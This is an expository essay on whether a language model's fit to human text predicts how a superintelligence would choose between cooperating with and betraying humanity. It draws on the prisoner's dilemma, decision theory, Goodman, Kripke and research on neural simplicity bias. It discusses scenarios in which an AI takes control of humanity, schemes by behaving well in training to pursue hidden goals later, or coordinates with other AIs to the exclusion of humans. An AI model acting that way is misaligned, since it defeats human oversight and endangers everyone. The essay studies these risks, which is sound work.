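# What matching human behavior in training tells us about an AI's novel high-stakes decisions

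## The question and the ideas it rests on

Language models are AI systems that learn from enormous collections of human writing, and they reproduce much of what people say and choose. Some people conclude that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks) built from a language model would also decide like a person when it had to choose between cooperating with humanity and betraying it. On this view, the AI's choice would depend on the same reasoning as ours, so humans who cooperate could count on it to cooperate too.

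*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a superintelligence descended from language models will carry the deep structure of human values as part of what it is. This is a related claim, but it is about values, while the inference about choices requires the AI's decision to be correlated with the human decision, so that one is evidence about the other. An AI could care about much of what people care about and still make decisions unrelated to what any particular person decides.

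Critics of the inference argue that the decisions that matter are very different from anything in the training data, and that many rules that agree on human text give different answers in such cases. Its defenders reply that large models have inductive biases, or tendencies to settle on one rule over another when both fit the data, and that these biases lead the models to apply human habits of judgment in new situations. Others hold that even if an AI continued to resemble humans, this would not ensure that it cooperates, because it gains by cooperating only if what humans do depends on what it does.

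### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The usual model for this kind of choice is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the one-shot version, the players cannot communicate and play only once, so neither can later punish or reward the other.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses a version in which the players' lives are at stake. Two civilizations glimpse each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. Each sends one player. A player who cooperates accepts a 1% risk of dying. A player who defects adds no risk to themselves but imposes a 2% risk of death on the other. The risks for players A and B are as follows.

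| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 1%, B 1% | A 3%, B 0% |
| **A defects** | A 0%, B 3% | A 2%, B 2% |

(The 3% is the sum of two separate risks, which is very nearly exact when the risks are this small.) In either column, A is one percentage point safer by defecting, and B's position is the same. If both defect for this reason, each faces a 2% risk when they could have faced 1%.

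A might still have a reason to cooperate if A's choice is evidence about B's. Let C stand for the probability that B cooperates if A cooperates, minus the probability that B cooperates if A defects. Write p for the first probability and q for the second, so that C = p − q. A's risk of death is then:

- 1% + 2% × (1 − p) if A cooperates
- 2% × (1 − q) if A defects

Cooperating is the safer choice when 1% is less than 2% × (p − q), that is, when C is greater than 0.5. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If defecting harmed the other player ten times as much as cooperating harms the cooperator, C would only have to exceed 0.1.

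One half is a demanding requirement. Suppose B cooperates 80% of the time when A does and 40% of the time when A does not. C is then only 0.4, even though the connection looks strong, and A faces a 1.4% risk by cooperating, compared with 1.2% by defecting.

It is also easy to confuse C with how often B cooperates. If B cooperates 95% of the time no matter what A does, C is zero. A selfish A would then cut the risk from 1.1% to 0.1% by defecting. So even a very good record of a model cooperating about as often as people do is not enough to determine C.

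Christiano separates this kind of correlation from two other reasons to cooperate, kindness and reciprocity. If A values B's survival more than half as much as its own, kindness is enough reason for A to cooperate even when C is zero. Reciprocity applies when B predicts A's choice and makes the same one. He treats the three as roughly additive, so a little kindness lowers the C a player needs. The claim that an AI will inherit human values is about kindness, while the claim that its choices will match ours because it learned from us is about C. Without kindness or reciprocity, C has to meet the threshold alone.

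Christiano considers C very hard to estimate. He thinks it is probably not zero but could be extremely small even between two people from different civilizations. Part of the difficulty is that what a player already knows can remove most of the correlation. Someone who has watched many others play the game already has a good idea of what the next player will do, so they learn little more from their own decision.

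### Playing against a copy

The argument for cooperating is clearest when B is an exact copy of A. Both will reason in the same way and reach the same answer, so C is 1, and either both face a 1% risk or both face a 2% risk. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term superrationality for the idea that players who reason alike should choose knowing that their choices will match. Some decision theorists also argue for cooperating with anyone sufficiently similar, because doing so makes it more likely that they cooperate too. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies that argument to the inhabitants of civilizations elsewhere in a very large universe or multiverse.

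Superrational players share a way of deciding, but the choice it leads to depends on the game and is not always generous. In another of Hofstadter's games, twenty people who cannot communicate are each offered a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one of them asks for it. If they all reason alike and either all ask or all hold back, nobody gets anything. The best common policy is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody collects.

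Decision theorists disagree about whether a match between choices is a reason to do anything. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes. A's choice cannot affect the copy's, and A is safer defecting whatever the copy does, so they defect. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what it is evidence for. Cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates, which means a 1% risk instead of 2%, so they cooperate. Functional decision theorists judge an act by what follows if their decision procedure outputs it. The copy runs the same procedure and so makes the same choice, so they also cooperate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who set out functional decision theory, include this game among their test cases as the "Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma". *Decisions are not about changing the world*, an online essay, works through it along with their other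 dilemmas.

Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree in other cases, because evidential decision theory counts any statistical link between an act and an outcome, while functional decision theory counts such a link only if it comes from the reasoning itself. Dependence between two agents' choices that comes from similar reasoning, without causal contact, is called logical correlation. A strict causal decision theorist ignores links that aren't causal, so even a perfect resemblance between humans and an AI would give no reason to cooperate.

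Exact copies are rare, so most of the argument is about what happens as agents become less alike. Nguyen and colleagues, in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, start with a copy who differs only in the color of their shoes, which should make almost no difference to the decision. They expect the link between the two agents' decisions to weaken as the differences become more important. They also treat this link as a property of particular decisions, not of the agents who make them. Two agents can think alike about cooking, grammar and office politics, yet decide whether to betray someone in unrelated ways. So even with evidence that a language model resembles people in general, we still need a reason to think the resemblance extends to the decision in question.

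Humans and a superintelligence would also face different options. Humans choose whether to build or release it, and it then chooses how to treat them. Nguyen and colleagues think agents with different options can still face the same decision. In one of their examples, three agents (perhaps copies of one language model with slightly different prompts) have different actions available, but each can describe its choice as keeping money or giving it away, which makes the decision the same for all three. This works if the other agent describes its situation the same way. That is plausible for copies of one model, but much less certain for a human and a machine that differ in what they know and can do.

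### How a language model comes by its behavior

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The training algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of pieces. Formally, it minimizes the average of −log P(next piece | preceding text).

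That average is taken over the training distribution, meaning the situations the training examples come from and how often each occurs. Common situations count heavily in the average, rare ones count very little, and a situation that never occurs has no direct effect on what the model learns. Situations that are rare or absent in the training distribution are called out of distribution. Human writing includes plenty of fiction about machines that could overpower their makers, but no record of what a real machine did when it could.

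Pretraining also teaches a model to imitate many different people, because predicting text well requires continuing an honest person's letters and a swindler's with equal skill. Knowing that a model behaves like people therefore doesn't yet tell us which people it will behave like.

Post-training determines much of that. This later stage uses examples or rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers train the model on sample conversations, on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and on tasks with a checkable result, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. Some of this material reflects human behavior as much as the original text does, but a reward for passing tests reinforces any method that gets the code to pass, whether or not a person would have used it. A superintelligence built this way would owe its behavior to both stages, so the premise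 that it "learned from human text" describes only part of its training.

### Decision functions and decision procedures

People on both sides of the dispute talk about whether an AI "thinks like us", which can mean that it has the same decision function as we do or the same decision procedure. A decision function maps each situation to a choice, or to the probability of each choice if the agent chooses partly at random, regardless of the mechanism involved. A decision procedure is the mechanism or reasoning that produces the choices.

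Different procedures can compute the same function. One person multiplies 12 by 15 by adding up fifteen twelves, and another takes ten twelves and adds half as much again. Both get 180. If their methods agree for every pair of numbers, we can't tell from their answers which method each person used.

The same holds for cooperation. If a model and a person have the same decision function, they make the same choice in every situation, even if they reach it by very different procedures. A critic who objects that a neural network does not work like a brain therefore has to give some reason to think that the two functions differ in the cases that matter.

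A procedure is still evidence about the function it computes. Two procedures that agree on every problem anyone has tried may disagree on the next one, and knowing how they work is often the best way to guess where. A defender of the inference therefore has reason to show that models reason as people do, since that would make agreement on new cases less of a coincidence. But the dispute is about the function, particularly its output in a few situations that nobody has been able to test.

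### Where the dispute arose

The question of whether an AI's decisions would correlate with ours predates the current argument about human text. Oesterheld took it up in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, as part of his work on superrationality. He suspected that human minds and AIs might correlate much more weakly than evolved minds do with each other, because AIs are designed. He also worried that a superintelligence might know so much about human behavior that it wouldn't need to cooperate to make human cooperation more likely. He still favored cooperating with AIs, reasoning that a rational AI would commit itself to cooperation before it acquired that knowledge. Language models complicate his first worry, because their developers train them on the output of evolved minds.

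The sharper version came out of online debates about whether superintelligences would coordinate with each other and leave humans out. Some people hoped to keep a group of powerful AIs in check by setting them against one another. Yudkowsky thought this hopeless. He argued that twenty entities much smarter than their makers would find a way to work together if they all gained by it. His reason was that they could model one another's thinking, not that they would have similar goals. Humans could not model the AIs' thinking well enough to join the arrangement. In Christiano's terms, this is closer to reciprocity than to correlation by resemblance.

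Yudkowsky put the claim most briefly in a reply to Wei Dai, another early contributor to this area of decision theory. They were commenting on a post in which Soares argued that an AI would not share the universe with humans out of goodwill. Dai recalled that Yudkowsky had once seemed to take a friendlier view of agents that follow logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory. Yudkowsky doubted this and replied that he would have said such agents "coordinate well with each other (and not so with us)".

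Dai was not satisfied, because he read the old comments as implying that a human should be able to cooperate with such an agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. That would seem to mean that people could build an unaligned superintelligence and expect it to treat them well in return. Another commenter answered that this follows only if the decision to build the AI depends on whether it would cooperate. Yudkowsky said he had been thinking not of humans but of less capable players that could still simulate the others faithfully. Dai then quoted an old comment in which the player was clearly a human, namely himself.

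In the argument over the twenty AIs, one participant objected that AIs built by deep learning would be brain-like and not very different from people, so humans and one AI might just as well ally against another AI. Someone else called this wishful thinking and asked for a written argument. Elsewhere, a commenter argued more specifically that human intelligence is the process that generated language models' richest training data, so a system that predicts the data well may have had to learn something like that process.

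## The case that human text leaves novel decisions open

The argument against relying on a model's resemblance to people has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Many decision functions fit human text about equally well.
2. Functions that agree on human text can give different answers in situations that the text does not cover.
3. The choices that would settle how a superintelligence treats people are situations of that kind.
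4. So a model's fit to human text is weak evidence about how it would make those choices.

The claim is only that nobody can work out from an AI's fit to human text what it would do in such a case. This doesn't mean the AI would betray people. If its function departs from ours there, it might be kinder to us than we would be to it.

### Many functions fit the same record

Counting shows that many functions from situations to actions fit any finite record of behavior. If there are only three situations, and an agent either cooperates or defects in each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. Observing the agent in two of the situations rules out six of these functions. The remaining two both match the observations but differ on the third situation. With n unobserved situations, 2ⁿ functions fit the record, and exactly half of them prescribe cooperation in any given unobserved situation.

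Almost all of those functions have no pattern, and no one expects a model to learn one. The premises matter only if a model might learn one of the rival functions, and plausible candidates are easy to find. Each of these rules accounts for a great deal of human conduct: "cooperate whenever someone could punish you for defecting", "cooperate with anyone whose help you may need later", and "cooperate because other people's interests matter". Whichever rule people follow, they write much the same letters, contracts and apologies. The rules call for different behavior when someone has nothing to fear from the other party and nothing more to gain.

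Human text does include small cases of that sort. Travelers tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and people hand in wallets that nobody saw them find. These cases count against the simple rule about punishment, but less against a slightly different rule: people carry over habits from dealings where betrayal harms the betrayer, and drop them when the gain is large enough.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter doubt that a learner would pick up this kind of split. They are responding to the suggestion that an AI trained to imitate people might pursue some goals optimally rather than as a human would. They write that it would be "curiously cumbersome" for a model of the whole dataset to have people acting like people in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few special ones. That is a good objection to a model that needs a list of exceptions.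 But the rule "cooperate when someone can punish you" has no exceptions, and it may well be shorter than an accurate description of human loyalty. Whether large models tend to learn simple functions, and which functions are simple for them, depends on their inductive biases.

### Grue, quus and the no-free-lunch theorem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He called a thing grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. If the date is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all are grue. But the first emerald dug up in January will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

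Which description counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Grue seems artificial because we need a date to define it in terms of green and blue. But Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with grue and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date and green otherwise) would need a date to define green. He thought we rightly prefer "green" because people have long used it to make successful predictions. A neural network develops its own internal vocabulary during training, which may differ from ours.

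Saul Kripke's version, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns a person following a rule. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic asks how they know that they meant plus all along and not "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If they meant quus, the right answer is 5. Every sum they did before this one fits both rules. Kripke's skeptic goes further than Goodman and claims that no fact about the person settles which rule they were following.

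Unlike with Kripke's adder, there is a fact about which function a language model computes. The model's adjustable numbers fix the probability of every output for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. We don't know what the model would do with those inputs until developers run it on them, and nobody can stage a genuine opportunity to overpower humanity as a test. Further training would also change the numbers, and therefore the function.

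Both puzzles apply equally to whether bread will be nourishing tomorrow and whether an old friend will keep a secret, yet hardly anyone stops trusting either because of them. So a critic has to explain why the worry is worse for an AI. The usual explanation is that other people have the same kind of brain as we do and went through the same kind of childhood, which gives us a reason beyond their record to expect them to agree with us in new cases. An AI that learned from our writing shares the record, but it is an open question how much it shares of the mechanism that produced it.

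The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a related result in 1996, one of several called "no free lunch" theorems. In its simplest version, if every function a learner might have to learn counts equally, all learning methods make the same average number of errors in situations outside their training data. When there are two options, they do no better than a coin toss. The example with three situations shows why, since the surviving functions always split evenly.

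The theorem establishes that a learner's success on unseen cases depends on how well its inductive bias matches what it is learning, not just on how well it fits the training data. It does not establish that language models generalize badly. The result depends on counting all functions equally, which gives nearly all the weight to patternless ones. The world does have patterns, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses. Critics who cite the theorem against people who trust the inductive biases of large models are assuming an equal weighting that those people reject.

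### What is unusual about the decisive choices

Nearly every conversation with a chatbot is a sequence of words that appears nowhere in its training data, and models usually handle these conversations adequately. The argument therefore works only if the decisive choices are new in some way that cooperation might depend on.

One such respect is that the AI would be far more capable than anyone it was dealing with. Human conduct reflects both what people want and the mistakes they make in trying to get it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that we can't separate the two from behavior alone, even if we favor the simplest explanation. A common method assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value to them, so they usually pick good options and sometimes slip at random. But people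 also make systematic mistakes, which this method can misread as preferences.

Suppose a woman returns a lost wallet. She may want the owner to have it, or she may want the money but greatly overestimate her chance of getting caught. Both explanations fit what she did. An AI that learned her aims without her misjudgments would return the wallet if the first were true and keep it if the second were. The more capable the AI, the more often it would face cases where human weaknesses no longer make these different aims produce the same behavior.

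The act would also be irreversible. People can usually patch up a quarrel or repay a debt late, and most writing about betrayal comes from people who could make such amends. An AI that had taken control from humanity would not need to give it back. Irreversibility also limits what people can learn beforehand. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting disaster, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasizes the "first critical try". Scientists can normally retry as often as they need, but a failure here would leave no one to try again. People also can't have a record of how an AI makes this sort of choice until at least one AI has made it.

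Nobody could punish the AI for a betrayal, either. Even the most absolute rulers needed soldiers who would obey them, had to sleep, and eventually died. Most people are far more constrained by the law, their reputation and their need for their neighbors' goodwill. The traveler's tip shows that some decency survives without these constraints, but people have only ever shown it when the stakes were small or the constraints were temporarily absent.

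Finally, an AI is a set of numbers in a file, so another AI may be able to copy it, run it and study how it reaches its decisions. People have to judge one another's intentions from words, faces and past behavior. An AI could cooperate with other AIs that can check that it will, and treat everyone else differently. It is hard to say what the human decision function is for this case, because no human has ever dealt with some parties who could read their reasoning and others who could not.

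Human life has partial parallels to each of these features but none to their combination. The third premise is most convincing when it is about the combination.

Cohen and Hutter agree that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that an AI that took such control and then let humanity die out would be such a poor imitation of a person that anyone could tell the difference. An advanced imitator would presumably imitate well, so it wouldn't do this. They add that very few humans with the power to prevent human extinction would accept it.

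This argument is strong when applied to how an AI might gain power. People rarely or never write malware and bribe officials in order to take over the world, so a faithful imitator would rarely or never do so either. The argument is weaker for an AI that already has the power, perhaps because people gave it control of their armies and power stations one contract at a time. Training can only test how well an AI imitates people in situations that people have been in. There is no human conduct to compare with the AI's once it has that much power, so the claim that few people would accept extinction is a plausible guess, without a record of behavior to support it.

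Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is also limited to systems trained only by imitation. They regard agents that learn long-term planning from rewards as a serious danger, because developers train these agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. Current assistants are also rewarded for completing tasks during post-training, so the argument covers only part of what shapes their behavior.

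### Whether history and fiction fill the gap

A defender can object that human writing is full of choices like these. It records thousands of years of conquest and colonization, and it includes many novels about machines that turn on their makers.

History contains many cases of people who had others at their mercy, but those cases don't support a single lesson. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* concludes that the stronger party often dictates the future while the weaker one loses all say in it. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that agents with conflicting goals, both across species and among human groups, have often settled into arrangements that were not catastrophic for anyone, and that there is no reason to expect worse odds between humans and AI. A model that learns from the whole record learns both patterns, and the record doesn't determine which one applies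 to the new case. Conquerors also had rivals, and they usually wanted their subjects' labor or taxes, which an AI that could build its own workers would not need.

Fiction is closer in subject but weaker as evidence. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd named Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, says people commonly believe anyone with such a ring would do the same. Socrates spends much of the rest of the book arguing that even someone with the ring is better off being just. A model can learn from this that people disagree about what they would do if no one could catch them.

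In stories about powerful machines, the character who makes the choice is not a person. A model trained on these stories would learn what authors think a machine would do, or what they think would sell, and in many of the stories the machine turns against people. Even a model that fit them perfectly would not be copying a human choice.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen in which a model mistakes its own recent actions for the opening of a story about a superintelligence and keeps acting in character. They answer that a novelist who writes about a machine taking over the world does not know how to do it, so the novel, and a model's imitation of it, would contain at most the outline of a plan. That is reassuring if all of a system's abilities come from imitation, but less so if it learned to plan by some other method, because it could then take the goal from the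 story and work out the plan itself.

### How much a perfect match is worth

A small calculation makes the conclusion more precise. We sort all the functions a model might end up with into three groups and weight each group by how likely it is before anyone has compared the model with people. The weights are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

| Group of functions | Weight before the comparison | Weight after a perfect match |
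|---|---|---|
| The human function | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Rivals that also fit human text | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Functions that do not fit | 0.95 | 0 |

Now suppose the model matches human text perfectly. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each weight by the probability of seeing that match if the group contains the model's function, and then divide by the total. The human function and its fitting rivals would both certainly produce the match, and the rest would certainly not. Let s be the probability that the model computes the same decision function as people in the case at hand. Then

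s = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.95 × 0) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2.

The match has raised s from 1% to 20%, but another trillion words of the same kind would leave it there, because they would multiply both remaining weights by 1 again. Only a different kind of evidence can change s, such as a test that the rivals fail. If a test eliminated half of the rivals' weight, s would rise to 0.01/0.03, or about 0.33. It would have to eliminate three quarters for s to reach 0.5.

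The calculation assumes that the rivals' answers in the novel case are independent of ours, though they may still agree with ours by chance. If a rival cooperates half the time, whatever people do, then the AI cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 when the human function cooperates, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 when it defects. The AI matches people's choice 60% of the time, but C, the difference between the two probabilities, is only 0.2. In Christiano's game with the two civilizations, a selfish player needs C to be greater than 0.5. In the version where defecting does ten times as much harm, 0.2 would be enough.

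Much of the result depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. Many rivals may differ from the human function only in things unrelated to betrayal, such as how often to apologize, and share our answer in the decisive case for the same reasons. If half of the rivals' weight belongs to such functions, s is (0.01 + 0.02)/0.05 = 0.6. The starting weights matter just as much. If we swap them, so that the human function has 0.04 and its rivals have 0.01, the same match gives an s of 0.8.

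A critic of the inference therefore has to argue that the rival functions carry much more weight than the human function, and that they give different answers in the cases that matter. The number of possible functions alone supports neither claim.

### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky (2023) offers a reason to give the human function little weight. He argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training a language model such as GPT on human text does not train it to be human. He asks readers to imagine being in a box, predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether this task demands more than human intelligence.

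His examples show that it does not. Somewhere online there is probably a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A person can write such a list by choosing the primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting it from left to right has to factor each number, which is vastly harder. The same problem arises with a list of hashes, each followed by its original text. A hash is a string that a computer produces by scrambling a text in a way that is practically impossible to reverse. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists only had to report what happened, but a model has to predict how the experiment turned out.

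Errors are the example closest to decisions. Predicting which mistake a person will make takes knowledge that the person doesn't need in order to make it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows you so well that she plays all your errors correctly, without being prone to them herself. He concludes that the models have a different and harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do.

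This is a claim about the decision procedure, and it affects s indirectly. While the actress plays you, her decision function is the same as yours. In a situation new to both of you, what she does depends on how she was playing you. She may still match you if she was working through your reasons, but there is much less reason to expect that if she was relying on a thorough study of your past behavior.

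Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He accepted that predicting text doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, but he thought the argument about human thinking was wrong. He argued that brains also predict their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit on difficulty either. For example, the physicists who discovered the Higgs boson had to predict the results of a huge number of particle collisions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay cited in the same exchange, treats the next piece of text as the model's equivalent of sensory input. If both tasks can be arbitrarily difficult, the difficulty of predicting text can't show that a model thinks differently from a human.

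According to Kulveit, the important factors are the data each system receives, how it is built and how much computation it can use. Limited computation could lead a model to think as a person would, or to predict a person's output by some very inhuman method. His account of errors offers defenders some support. Random slips are not worth predicting, but he thinks the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to emulate the process that led to them. If this holds for decisions too, a model might acquire something close to the human procedure because predicting us that way takes the least computation.

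Yudkowsky answered that he had only been rebutting the idea that models can't become smarter than the people whose text they learn from. He agreed that a comparison of the two tasks in the abstract would be false, and said he hadn't meant to make one. Kulveit still considered that step of the argument invalid. A later review comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made the simpler point that our reason to expect different thinking should be that the task is different, not that it is harder. That seems right, and it leaves Yudkowsky with a weaker but more defensible argument. Predicting millions of people is a different task from being one of them, so we shouldn't assume the solution is the same.

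In another comment, Christiano agreed that GPTs are predictors and expected them to think in ways very unlike humans. But he said the training task alone doesn't settle whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. One test is to have the model predict how a news story will turn out, first directly and then by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. If the second method gives better answers, the model has learned to copy useful steps of human thought, and those steps work for it for the same reasons they work for us.

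We would have more reason to expect a model of that kind to decide as we would in new situations, because it would reach its decisions through human steps. Christiano thought that a model near the theoretical limit of prediction would rely little on those steps. But he expected AI to transform the world long before it got near that limit, so he considered it an empirical question whether the systems that matter would rely on them.

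He also doubted that we can infer much from the task's difficulty about models that perform it imperfectly. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player can win a third of the time without breaking it.

Another review comment observed that the question was becoming academic by 2024, because developers were also training models on human ratings and on text written by other models. This makes Yudkowsky's post a less accurate description of current systems, but it does not help the people he was arguing against. Their inference relied on the models having learned from humans, and these later stages of training include a good deal of material that did not come from humans.

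Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, in Astral Codex Ten, doesn't mention Yudkowsky's post but makes a more general charge, that people who dismiss language models as "just" predictors of the next word confuse levels of optimization. Evolution selected humans for reproduction and gave them brains that learn largely by predicting their senses, but someone doing a math problem is thinking about math, not about sex or their next sensation. AI companies likewise gave their models a learning method based on predicting the next word, but what this method produces inside the model need not look like word prediction.

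Alexander cites research by Anthropic, which makes Claude, on how the model predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents the position in the line as a helix in six dimensions and compares quantities by rotating such shapes. He notes that brain cells that help track location also appear to use strange high-dimensional shapes. In his view, both people and models reason in ordinary ways at one level and rely on bizarre mechanisms beneath it, though he allows that some differences between them may prove important.

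The charge applies to Yudkowsky's argument insofar as he infers how models think from the task they were trained on, but it applies equally to the inference he opposes. Anyone who says "It learned to predict human text, so it will decide like a human" is also inferring what the model is like inside from its training task. Alexander himself gives an example of how far a mind can depart from what it was trained to do. A monk takes a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction, in circumstances very different from those in which it evolved.

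## The case that large models carry human heuristics into new situations

Defenders of the inference can accept that a vast number of functions fit human text, because training is more likely to produce some of these functions than others. If it very rarely produces the ones that depart from human choices in novel situations, it doesn't matter how many of those there are.

This can greatly change s, the probability that the model computes the same decision function as people in the case at hand. In the earlier illustration, the human function had a starting weight of 0.01 and its rivals had 0.04, so a perfect match with human text brought s to 0.2. Suppose instead that the rivals have a combined weight of 0.001, and the functions that don't fit have the remaining 0.989. After the same match,

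s = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 1 + 0.989 × 0) = 0.01 / 0.011 ≈ 0.91.

The model's observed behavior is the same in both calculations. If the rivals' choices are again independent of ours, C is also about 0.91, far above the threshold of 0.5 in Christiano's game.

More generally, if the rivals together weigh r times as much as the human function, s is 1/(1 + r), so s exceeds 0.5 only when the rivals weigh less in total than the human function. Their number doesn't matter by itself, since a trillion rivals with a weight of 10⁻¹⁵ each add up to only 0.001. The reply therefore depends on evidence about which functions training tends to produce.

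### Why training favors simple functions

Many neural networks have more adjustable numbers than training examples. These networks usually predict new cases well, even though they could fit the examples by memorizing them, including their accidental details. Statisticians long expected such networks to memorize the examples and then predict new cases badly, a failure known as overfitting.

One explanation is that many settings of a network's numbers compute the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complex ones. For example, suppose we write a 100-bit computer program by tossing a coin for each bit. If the first 10 bits are enough to specify a function, the other 90 can be anything. Then 2⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs compute that function, so we get it with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If a function takes 60 bits to specify, only 2⁴⁰ programs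 compute it, and its probability is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

There are also many more complex functions than simple ones. Roughly 2⁶⁰ functions take 60 bits to specify, and only about 2¹⁰ take 10 bits. But each 60-bit function is less likely than each 10-bit function by the same factor, so we are about as likely to get some 10-bit function as some 60-bit function. Without this bias toward simple functions, nearly every function that fit the data would be a complex one that fit by accident.

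Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this bias in small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output (*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, 2023; published in Nature Communications in 2025). Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, K, with an upper limit of about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants. K measures how poorly a standard method compresses the function's list of 128 outputs.

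They then trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the test half. The trained networks did much better, provided the function they had to learn was simple.

To check that the simplicity bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by starting the networks from a wider spread of random numbers. These networks still fit all 64 training cases, but they made significantly more errors on the test half when the target was simple. Even in these networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. So a network that strongly favors simplicity won't necessarily generalize well.

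This bias seems to survive training, even though networks don't learn by random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found that training produced functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling would if only the samples that fit the data were kept. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the bias in networks with many layers. The London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026) describes a proof by the physicist Thomas Fink that, in a simplified layered machine, depth alone makes the probability of an output fall exponentially with its complexity.

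These results are good evidence against treating all the functions that fit the training data as equally likely. But they come from toy systems, and no one has measured how complex the human decision function and its alternatives are for a large language model.

### The dispute over counting

A similar argument took place over scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that a great many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that behaves well for other reasons needs fairly specific goals. If so, training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things equal.

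*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) parodies the counting argument. Far more functions overfit their training data than generalize from it, so by the same logic we should expect every network to overfit. The paper's example is a network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has over 430 million digits. Hardly any of those functions get even half of the other problems right, yet the network learned to add.

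Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such functions by rewarding networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance elsewhere. Many had settings close to those of networks that generalize well, but ordinary training didn't find them.

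Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability unless we have a reason to favor some. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we list the faces of a die, each gets one sixth, but if we list every angle at which it could come to rest, the principle implies that the die should often end up balanced on a corner. They reject the principle and put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

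Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments himself, argued in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the essay should have counted the ways to implement functions instead of the functions themselves. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. Only one line passes through them, but many programs draw it, because we can add any number of useless instructions to a short program. If we count programs, the line accounts for a large share of the total, and the argument correctly predicts that a learner will generalize.

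The coin-tossing example uses the same reasoning, so this kind of counting amounts to an argument about simplicity. Belrose saw no reason to expect reasoning about idealized computers to apply to neural networks. Hubinger said he would be happy to count the settings of real networks, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively.

Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican restaurants and one Indian restaurant. If we know nothing about his tastes, we can reasonably guess that he ate Chinese food. Then we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but it isn't clear that this should change our guess about his dinner.

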